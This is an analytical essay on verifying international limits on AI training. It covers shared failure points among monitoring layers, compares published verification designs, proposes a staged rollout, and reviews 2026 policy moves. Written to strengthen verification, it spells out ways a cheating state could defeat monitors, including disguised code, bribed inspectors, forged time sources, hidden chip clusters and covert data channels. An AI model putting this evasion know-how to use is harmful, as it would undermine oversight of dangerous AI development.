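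Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative. If the second method's hard inputs were a different 10%, the two programs in the example would never fail together. Programs written by two methods that find different inputs hard can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

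For B, the inputs are violations, and some are hard for many layers to detect, such as using monitored chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning on a hidden cluster. B should therefore test every layer on the same set of staged violations and record which ones each layer misses. The average detection rate would be misleading because A will choose a violation that most layers miss, rather than one at random as Knight and Leveson's test generator did.

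Such tests can reveal shared weaknesses but can hardly rule them out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare. B would have trouble even with a modest target. To be 95% confident that fewer than one violation in a thousand gets past both layers, B would have to stage about 3,000 violations and have none get past both.

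### Drawing the dependencies

B can also look for shared causes in the design itself:

1. List the layers that check each of the four claims about declared and undeclared work.
2. For each layer, trace every step from the violation to an accusation that other states would believe, and write down what each step depends on.
3. Mark every dependency that appears in more than one layer.
4. Remove each marked item in turn. If this leaves any claim without a working check, the item is a *single point of failure*.
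5. Note whether B would notice the loss.

Suppose B plans to check known data centers with three layers:

| Dependency | Chip attestation | Power meters | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Nvidia | Company M | Company M |
| Keys | Nvidia's certificates | Company M's signing key | None |
| Firmware | Version 8 | Meter firmware | None |
| Time source | B's time server | B's time server | B's time server |
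| Reference data | Approved firmware hashes | Reruns on one trusted cluster | Reruns on the same cluster |
| Staff | Inspection team 1 | Inspection team 1 | Inspection team 1 |
| Communication link | A's network | None; inspectors read the meters on site | B's own fiber |
| Permission to enter | For spot checks | To read the meters | To inspect the cables |

If Company M is dishonest, B still has attestation, but if A bribes inspection team 1, B may have no working layer left, even though the design has three. A false time server could make one hour's power readings appear to match another hour's traffic, and B might never notice. A silent failure like this is usually more dangerous than one B would notice immediately, such as A refusing entry, because B goes on trusting the results.

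The IAEA does a small version of this audit when it requires that dual seals and cameras not share a failure mode. An AI agreement would have to apply the same requirement to everything that connects the devices, including the people who read the devices.

### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent" and expect that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with recomputation. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Their own account of how the layers would work reveals several shared dependencies:

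| Shared dependency | Layers it could defeat | Would B notice? |
|---|---|---|
| B's computer system for tracking findings, and its staff | All six | Perhaps not |
| Chips hidden before the agreement and run by a small, loyal team | All six, in the search for hidden sites | Probably not |
| A's permission to enter sites and meet employees | All except intelligence | Yes |
| Code disguised as ordinary AI work | The three technical layers | Probably not |
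| Seals and cameras | The three technical layers | Only if inspectors find signs of tampering |
| The trusted cluster that analyzes records | Taps and sensors, and possibly chip reports | Perhaps not |

The first row describes a single point of failure in the strict sense, because one corrupt official could delete the evidence from all six sources. B could reduce this risk by sending each layer's alarms to two separate offices.

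The second row describes a blind spot that the layers share. Locks in new chips and tracking from the factory don't cover chips that A has already hidden. The technical layers therefore depend on an initial search. That search relies largely on satellite images and on the same human layers that a small, loyal team would weaken.

Disguised code could defeat the technical layers. It could copy in finished weights without being detected by either the chips' own certificates or recomputation. It might also contain useless instructions that A declares but never runs, making the declared job appear to use more chip time than it did. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting code and data as an extra defense against all of these tricks, so one gap in that inspection could weaken several layers.

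Some layers also interfere with each other. Confidential computing strengthens the chips' reports, but it may encrypt the data that network taps need to read. Then A would have to supply the keys to a guarded machine or leave the encryption off during normal work. Better security software would protect the technical layers but make it harder for B's intelligence agencies to break into A's computers.

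The network taps may not count as a full layer at first, because recording all traffic between chips would require new hardware close to the chips. Taps placed farther away would record less, and Baker and colleagues expect them to serve more as a supplement to recomputation than as an independent guarantee.

Other connections between layers help B, since informants can also expose tampering with the technical layers. An expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know if a chip's design were changed.

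The six layers are "largely independent" in how they collect evidence, but much less so in how B would get access to that evidence and analyze it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each technical layer has a 70% chance of detecting a violation and each human layer has a 20% chance. If all six were independent, B would have a 98.6% chance of detection. If there is also a 20% chance that disguised code defeats all the technical layers, and a 50% chance that a loyal team defeats all the human ones, B's chance falls to 83%. Better code inspection that cut the 20% to 5% would raise B's chance to 94%, while adding another technical layer with the same weakness would raise it only to 84%.

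### Buying different equipment and hiring different people

Using several suppliers, as Cankaya proposes for the network taps, does not help if A has corrupted all of them in the same way. Using different methods usually offers better protection than using different suppliers. For example, if a hidden power cable bypasses an electricity meter, a heat sensor would still detect the heat produced by the extra power.

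Inspectors from several countries are harder for one government to control, but B should check whether they share an employer or interpreter, or depend on the same ally.

This variety is expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of writing N versions of a program at around N times the cost of one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are again experimenting with multiple versions. But if one model writes every version, they may share mistakes, much as the students' programs did. With extra hardware, A also has more devices to examine for hidden transmitters.

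Variety can also cause false alarms. In an earlier experiment with the interceptor problem, programs appeared to disagree because they had done the same arithmetic in different orders. Knight and Leveson avoided this by giving every student the same function for comparing numbers. In the UCLA study, a 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

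Designers of the sealed environment face the same choice. Its computers have to agree before it can release a verdict. Specifying every detail of their software would help them agree, but any mistake in the specification would then appear in all of them. The designers could allow more variety in the programs that judge a job, since these need to agree only on a short verdict.

### When the failure is deliberate

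Accident records, such as those of two pumps failing together at a power plant, give at best a lower limit on β, because they don't show how often a government will try to disable both devices deliberately. A could cut the electricity to the meters, cameras and taps at the same moment and blame a storm, even if those devices had not failed together in ten years.

A can also prepare in secret. Cankaya points out that an attacker could practice on replicas and use only the methods that prove reliable. A would still have to defeat every relevant layer at once, but it could wait until it had a method for each. When B removes an item in the fourth step of the audit, B should therefore assume that A has already compromised that item, however unlikely that seems. B should also pay teams of attackers to concentrate on the shared items.

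Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the system so that outsiders can test them, and keeping the rest secret. A cannot practice evading a check it does not know about, but outsiders cannot find flaws in that check either. A may also refuse to let an unexplained device into its building.

AI could make coordinated attacks easier. Baker and colleagues note that AI models may help find security flaws in code, and Cankaya assumes that attacking states will have help from AI. A could use one model to search the software of B's meters, cameras and analysis computers, and find flaws in products from unrelated companies within the same few weeks. Using different suppliers protects B less if A can break each additional product with little extra effort. A might even get the model it needs for these attacks from the secret training run it is trying to hide.

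B can search the same software for flaws first, but A may have the better model. Parts with little or no software, such as glass splitters and simple hashing circuits, would leave A less to attack. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI could make it easier to prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, which is now hard for complex software.

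## Choosing among the published designs

Researchers have published about ten designs for verifying AI agreements since 2023. They are hard to compare because they cover different parts of verification. Shavit's chain of logs and reruns and the zero-knowledge proofs of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check one declared training run. FlexHEG's guarantee processors and Cankaya's network taps are equipment that could be used for many rules. Other researchers start from a whole agreement and ask which methods it would need.

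### Granting access or building a shared data center

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI first published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in 2024. They concede that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that states can often make up for this by granting more access. If State B has no device that shows where State A's chips are, for example, its inspectors can go and count them, though every visit gives B another chance to steal something from A. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings, because distributed training may let many small data centers work as one.

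Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a design that reveals less. The states would install narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centers and set up one shared data center, which both have verified, to run checks on secret material without exposing it. B would not have to trust A's 200,000 chips, though both states would need confidence in the shared data center. Verifying it is a much smaller task than vetting every chip, but still far beyond anything nuclear inspectors achieved with shared electronics. A flaw in the shared data center could corrupt every check that depends on it.

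Harack and colleagues deliberately choose difficult assumptions. They assume that training works almost as well across scattered sites as in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties must cover that work too. On these assumptions, they judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They expect only limited verification of AI weapons even then. States can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, because joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see how the resources are used.

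*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American and Chinese researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, inspectors belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second and network taps to the third. The tables below omit the paper because it is a basis for talks rather than a blueprint. Its main contribution may be its joint authorship, since a design from one side alone would start at a disadvantage.

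### Two plans for a whole agreement

MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop progress toward AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including some trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, such as DeepSeek-R1. The United States and China would lead a coalition, find existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones.

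The limit is a hundred times lower than the one in A and B's agreement, so hidden chips are far more dangerous. The 1,300 chips missing from A's accounts would take about six years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about three weeks to complete one of 10²⁴. A single eight-chip server could reach the monitoring threshold in 36 days.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would let a cheater do more with fewer chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help verify these restrictions. They believe the agreement would work technically if it started today, but admit that the political will does not exist and that the agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

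The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* takes almost the opposite approach to AI research, calling for all of it to be public so that each country can see what the other is doing. In the scenario, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the old ones and move them to audited sites. Companies keep training models there under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

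Openness makes verification easier, because a leak from a sealed room matters less if the algorithms are already public. But a secret project could also use the published research to get more out of the 1.5% of chips that the plan expects to miss. Scher and colleagues' restrictions would deny it that help, but B would then have to check what A's scientists are working on, which is much harder than counting the chips in a building.

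### The designs side by side

| Design | Rule to check | What carries most weight | Where trust ends | What covers hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | A limit on a training run | Chip logs and sampled reruns | Firmware, its signers and a neutral cluster | Tracking from the factory |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Several, including no large training run on known chips | Access for inspectors | People on site | Supply-chain tracking |
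| FlexHEG, 2025 | Almost any rule on a chip's work | A guarantee processor beside each chip | A device design, factory and enclosure that both sides accept | Nothing in the device itself |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on models, data and code in large projects | No single layer | Varies by layer | Chip tracking, informants and intelligence |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on data center computation | Verification devices and a joint data center | Equipment and a building that both sides have checked | National intelligence and satellites, for the broad picture |
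| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | No training above 10²⁴ operations; limits on research | Finding and gathering chips | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Supply records, power data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites |
| Cankaya, 2026 | Many, including approved models and uses | Network taps and sampled reruns | Each side's own devices, plus simple shared parts | Left out of the design |
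| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 | A declared run follows its description | Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography and network taps | Nothing |
| *Plan A*, 2026 | Inference only at first, limited training later | Moving chips to audited sites | Auditors and monitoring devices | Customer records; the rest should be too few to matter for a decade |

Only some of the designs come with a timetable. The next table gives one where it exists.

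| Design | New hardware and time | What its proposers say is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Logging firmware and a neutral cluster | A defense against every forged record; a method for reinforcement learning |
| Scher and Thiergart | Little, if inspectors get enough access | Many of the best technical methods |
| FlexHEG | A device for each chip or server | A way to stop signers secretly extending old firmware |
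| Baker and colleagues | Taps, sensors, trusted clusters and perhaps new chips | Technical layers that a cheater cannot get around |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification devices and a joint data center; a few years | Acceptable checks on AI weapons |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing means to begin with | Political will; protection against better algorithms |
| Cankaya | Mostly off-the-shelf parts; weeks or months to install | A full account of network traffic; a procedure for failed checks |
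| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Taps; about 36 months to a proof of concept | Solutions to thirteen problems |
| *Plan A* | Changes to existing data centers; one to two years | Enough capacity to make those changes |

The designs in the first table are weakest on hidden chips. The three most detailed technical ones, FlexHEG, Cankaya's and the zero-knowledge design, do almost nothing about them. A government that picks any of these would still have to count chips and search for hidden ones, using methods from one of the broader plans.

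### Whether rivals need a chip that both trust

The best argument for trusted chips is that a chip's work can be monitored most directly from within the chip itself. Baker and colleagues expect that security features built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other layer. A guarantee processor could also stop a forbidden job before it finishes, whereas B, monitoring from the outside, might discover the job only after A has the model.

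Cankaya argues against them because nuclear inspectors failed to develop a complex device that both sides trusted. A design that needs no such device can also work with the chips A already has, but it relies on guards, enclosures and cable inspections to keep A honest.

Cankaya's argument is stronger for any agreement in the next few years, because nobody can add a new root of trust to A's existing chips. It is a weaker reason to stop research on trusted chips, because if they worked, they would add evidence that a hidden cable could not remove.

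### Six layers or one strong core

Baker and colleagues based their design on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Security features in chips may require A to replace insecure hardware, while taps and sensors would probably need trusted clusters to analyze what they record. The human layers could start soonest. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

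The alternative is to put most of the effort into one core, such as taps and recomputation, and use the other methods to guard it. Cankaya's core records evidence separately from evaluating it, so B could later replace the sealed rooms with zero-knowledge proofs and keep the taps. A single core also gives A fewer foreign devices to worry about and lets attackers hired to test it concentrate on one system.

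The choice depends on how likely each system is to contain a serious flaw, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose B can choose either one core with a 90% chance of detecting a violation or three independent layers with a 50% chance each. Together the layers have an 87.5% chance, so the core is slightly better and probably raises fewer false alarms. Now suppose the core and each layer have a one-in-four chance of containing a flaw that makes them useless. The core's chance of detecting a violation falls to 67.5%, while the layers' combined chance falls only to about 76%.

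Redundancy is therefore most valuable while the equipment is new. Since nobody has tested any of these systems against a real state, B should keep several options open. Amodo, which is building one of the pilots, also wants many teams to develop rival designs for specific claims instead of settling on one plan. If one design survives years of attacks, the case for concentrating on it will be much stronger than it is today.

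### Detailed evidence or simple limits

Simple limits aim to make large-scale training impractical without examining individual jobs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests disconnecting the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and replacing them with links of around 100 megabytes a second. A stricter version uses taps to verify that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second. One full set of adjustments to A's 500-billion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would then take much longer to send:

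| Speed of the link | Time to send 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 1.25 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 83 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 58 days |

This design is attractive because inspectors can check a cable without seeing A's weights, code or users' messages. The strictest bandwidth limit may be too tight, though, because a busy rack needs, by another estimate, a few megabytes a second to serve text. Training methods that send compressed summaries would also shorten the delays.

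How useful a speed limit is depends on the rule it supports. A rack with the capacity of 100 H100 chips would take 79 years to reach 10²⁶ operations alone, so A would have to connect many racks. The same rack could reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft in about nine and a half months without sending anything to its neighbors, so B would need other checks to enforce that limit, such as regular memory wipes.

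Cankaya argues in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that totals, such as the number of training operations or the share of chips used for inference, reveal too little to rule out covert work. An approved model can help design a weapon without changing either number. Detailed records would let B examine that job but put A's secrets at greater risk, so B should ask for them only if a rule in the agreement requires them. For a ban on very large training runs, slow cables and a reliable chip count may achieve more per dollar.

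### Stopping first or monitoring continued work

A complete shutdown is the easiest thing to verify at a known data center, because B doesn't have to determine what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues have another reason to halt training first. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm.

However, a long halt is expensive, and the states may abandon it. Astral Codex Ten cites the collapse of past arms control agreements as a reason for *Plan A* to keep AI development moving. People who benefit from continued progress have a reason to support the agreement. A total shutdown would also close services unrelated to dangerous training. David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would let data centers restart, and that having the tools nearly ready would make a treaty cheaper and more likely.

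As an intermediate option, the states could stop training but allow inference, which *Plan A* recommends as its first step. Lui points out that verifying training is arguably harder but would let some of it continue. Developing verification only for inference could leave negotiators with a choice between no limits on training and a complete ban. But B could more readily accept an imperfect method for inference than an imperfect one for training, because a small gap in a limit on training could hide the violation that the agreement is meant to prevent.

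### A government that needs something within months

If B wants an agreement in force within six months, it cannot wait for new chips or a joint data center. It should take the inspections and chip tracking from Scher and Thiergart, and the human layers from Baker and colleagues. A would shut down any site that it could not open to inspectors. At the others, it could continue inference after replacing the fast cables between racks.

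At about 100 chips per rack, A's 200,000 chips would fill about 2,000 racks. If A had left the fast cables in 20 of them, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. They would have to return often, since A could plug the cables back in. B could also try current sensors like Kimpson's, but that method has been tested on only a single chip, so it shouldn't be the main evidence yet.

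Even this modest system needs preparation. Among other further work, AI Futures Project suggests building the capacity to convert data centers to inference-only use, which is in progress but far from finished. Diplomacy may take longer. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help when a check fails, but it gives neither country the right to inspect the other.

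A government that only wants to slow its own companies could start with audited accounts of how they use their computing power. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland thinks nearly any restriction short of switching off the chips requires something like this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

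Dean and Larsen (2026) conclude in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that company logs are not robust enough alone, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. On 200,000 chips, a 6% error would be 12,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in eight months. A regulator that wants to shift a company's priorities might accept that margin, but a rival state probably would not.

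### A government that can order new hardware

With several years, B has time to build a core and test it properly. Cankaya's taps are the best starting point for known sites because they suit existing chips and many possible rules. The parts are mostly available, but B should start early on securing optical components that its own security agencies trust. A joint data center like the one Harack and colleagues propose could then handle the most sensitive work, such as testing whether A's unreleased models are dangerous. The states should keep the taps' original hashes outside the data center so that they can challenge a corrupt result.

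B should also fund zero-knowledge proofs, because they could eventually replace the machines that need to read A's data. If the proposed proof of concept fails after three years, B will still have the taps and the sealed rooms. Trusted security circuits are a slower investment. If A replaced 50,000 chips a year with ones containing such circuits, half of its 200,000 chips would still lack them after two years. In the meantime, B could use the circuits' reports as extra evidence but could not yet rely on them.

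B also has to pay for chip tracking and the search for hidden sites from the start. Waiting creates problems that better equipment cannot fix. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread and their supply chain may become less concentrated. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements of this kind will become impossible once anyone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's hardware.

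## Introducing verification in stages

State B could ask for a list of State A's chips now, but it would have to wait years for chips with circuits that both states trust. Until then, it would be sensible for the states to promise each other only what the equipment already in place can check.

The table divides the work into six stages. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so B keeps counting chips after it starts monitoring what they compute. The two states rely on a stage only after it has passed its entry test. The numbers in the tests are illustrative.

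| Stage | Claim it supports | Entry test | What A could still hide | If the next stage is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A has committed to a list of its sites, chips and large runs | The list matches the chipmakers' sales records within 2% | Anything missing from both | Open a few sites that B picks |
| Audited usage logs | Each kind of work took roughly the share of chip time A reported | Auditors find 95% of the mislabelled jobs that a test team plants | Rented chips; work under a false label | Lower any cap by the auditors' margin of error |
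| Chip counts and inspections | The declared chips are where A says they are | The missing chips would need over five years for a forbidden run | What the counted chips compute; chips hidden earlier | Disconnect fast cables, or shut sites down |
| Monitored inference | Declared chips run only approved models | Hired attackers spend three months failing to train a model on monitored racks | Text that a hidden cluster uses for training | Extend the halt on training |
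| Verified training | A run followed its declared code and data and stayed below the limit | B finds planted forgeries in a full-size trial, with few false alarms | A few false steps; secretly trained starting weights | Allow a few runs, at a few sites |
| Hardware-backed guarantees | Chips report forbidden work or refuse to do it | Both states have taken sample chips apart and approved the firmware | Work on older chips; a flaw in every new chip | Not applicable; outside monitoring continues |

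The stages can overlap. Inspectors could start counting chips while auditors are still setting up the logs. The entry tests should include attempts to sabotage the setup as well as the finished system, because a monitor like Kimpson's can fail silently if A corrupts its reference recording.

The states should agree on the entries in the last column before they sign. Otherwise they would have to negotiate them during a delay, when one state may already be benefiting from it.

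### Audited reports of computing use

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of what outsiders could verify now or soon includes the amount of computing power and how it is divided between training and inference. Dean and Larsen describe how an AI company could begin.

The company records every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also point to the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin. For a customer's request, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will be used for training. It also keeps the text unless it has promised the customer not to, in which case an auditor has to judge the request without reading it.

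The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers identify the jobs that make models more capable, including those that also make models safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this category has no precise definition. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

Their example shows a company before and after it shifts its computing power away from making models more capable:

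| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would lead to a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most AI research. They think this most likely won't be enough, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as *Plan A* or MIRI's draft treaty.

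Dean and Larsen also argue that the basic version of the audit is too weak to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to publish its figures gains little by falsifying them, but under a cap, every research job that passes for something else gives it an advantage over its competitors. Executives might lie, or a group of employees might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen worry most about research on chips outside the company's accounts and research under the wrong label, neither of which requires an outright lie. If managers reward teams for a low figure, engineers will tend to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favor.

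Each report would include descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power attributed to these projects went to improving capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. The reader would still have to recognize it from the company's own description.

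Further audit measures would have to bring the error down to the 6% that Dean and Larsen think is possible. According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm that the computing power they can see is divided as reported, and that the company uses no computing power they cannot see. The second task is harder, because a company might do its research with a competitor's models, and that work would appear in the competitor's logs as ordinary customer traffic.

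Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and the 6% error is a share of all its computing power. A 15% cap allows it 30,000 chips for capabilities research, but it could use another 12,000 undetected, exceeding the cap by 40%. It would still have cut such research by about two-thirds, from 132,000 chips (66% of the total) to 42,000. The audit could therefore verify a large shift in how companies use their chips, but not compliance with a precise limit.

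State B would have little reason to believe an audit that State A's own regulator had run, but the logs would still save time later. Once B installs network taps, A has to identify which traffic belongs to which job, and a company that already logs every job can do this much sooner.

### Inference first or training first

AI 2040, the website that presents *Plan A*, recommends monitoring inference first and verifying training later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes a similar starting point for American companies. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference.

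The cost of the equipment also favors this order. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's upfront cost. Taps on the much busier cables inside would probably have to be installed gradually. B can learn a lot about inference from the outside traffic, but the zero-knowledge design for verified training also needs records of the traffic between machines.

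*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives thresholds that could serve as entry tests for monitored inference. Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes would probably make training infeasible with current methods. So would recomputing outputs so thoroughly that hidden messages could use less than 0.01% of the channel. If a rack sends 5 megabytes a second, that leaves room for 43 megabytes a day, or about 11 million tokens. A's 2,000 racks would need two and a half years to smuggle out the 20 trillion tokens of attempts in the earlier reinforcement learning example.

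These measures might not work for long. The same essay estimates that governments would need about a year to put them in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that get around them. This would give governments about two years to prepare something better, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for verified training to take three years. The two-year estimate also assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for new training methods, which may be too optimistic.

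Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into monitoring inference, but accepts that it is useful and does not propose going straight to monitoring training. This position conflicts less with AI 2040 than it seems to, because states need not install equipment in the order researchers develop it. The states should install inference monitoring first but pay for research on monitoring both inference and training from the start.

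Lifland argues that a long halt can also create a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that builds up if the agreement delays training runs but not research. Models may then improve suddenly when training resumes, or a rival may steal the improvements before then. Monitoring inference does not fully prevent this build-up, because AI agents running on approved models can still help design better training methods. After a long halt, a limit of 10²⁶ operations could allow a much more capable model than before, so the states might have to restart training under a lower limit.

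### Keeping data centers shut until monitoring works

The states could shut their data centers when the agreement starts and reopen each one when it passes the test for monitored inference. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty signed today would require such a shutdown.

The main advantage of keeping A's chips off until B's taps are installed is that delays would hurt A, the party being checked. If the taps arrived six months late, A would lose six months of use, so it would want to help the installers. Letting the chips run in the meantime would give A six months of unmonitored work and no reason to hurry.

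B might then be tempted to fail A's equipment on purpose, so a third party should run the tests. The states also have to agree on the pace of reopening. If A has 200,000 chips, B has 100,000 and each reopens 10,000 a month, B will be at full capacity when A is only at half. Reopening the same percentage each month would preserve the balance between them, though B may have hoped the agreement would change it.

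A's 200,000 declared chips cost $6 billion at $30,000 each. If they stay useful for four years, leaving them idle for one wastes $1.5 billion, not counting the services people lose. A shutdown also makes hidden chips more valuable. A hidden cluster of 1,300 chips adds less than 1% to A's capacity while the declared chips are running, but it could be A's only source of computing power while they are off. If B had complied, it would have nothing comparable.

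A shutdown is therefore safest when it is short and B has already searched hard for hidden chips. A and B could shorten it by equipping one small data center in each country for verification before the agreement begins. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Amodo cites that experiment as a model for AI verification.

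### How far the pilots have come

Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. The firm is also working on memory wipes, power analysis and the hashing of network traffic. It wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most to them, because some of the tools help verify only one. For example, a tool that shows a model is the one that passed a safety test may not help check how a company trained it.

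Amodo has also graded the engineering work that *Plan A*'s monitoring requires. *Fides*, an open-source software project that tries out parts of the plan, reports the grades for 17 areas of work. Four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one was uncertain. These figures add up to 18, so either at least one is wrong or an area was counted twice. Even so, most of the work had not started or was not on track. The areas not yet started included new kinds of taps and software that makes inference repeatable. Security for the recomputation servers was not on track.

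Memory wiping was the uncertain method. Amodo's first wipe took 24 hours, nearly 300 times too long for a schedule of one wipe every five minutes.

Software can fill only some of these gaps, because six of the areas, including physical security and the installation of taps, are entirely physical. In a demonstration by *Fides*, which used real cryptography but synthetic chip activity, a simulated chip ran one hidden training step in each period of inference. Spot checks had about a 46% chance of catching it in any one period, and more than 99.7% over ten.

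Lucid Computing's test bed is closer to an entry test. Government-funded attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures. This matters because a company that designed its own tests could choose attacks it already knew how to stop. Nobody has yet run a test like Lucid's on a whole data center.

### Political proposals in 2026

Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of these companies signed the statement, according to Pluralsight's *What’s missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked for the means to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. In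 August the think tank IFP agreed that some preparation was justified but called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

On 29 September, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page agreement at the White House. It calls for "robust internal controls" and work with outside auditors, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it sets no penalties. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders. That change would make the agreement a better basis for audited usage logs, because a company could not hide a bad result.

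Amodei returned to the subject in an essay on 30 November, supporting pacing but calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) responds that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, audits of American companies would not be enough, and the later stages of verification would have to work between rival states.
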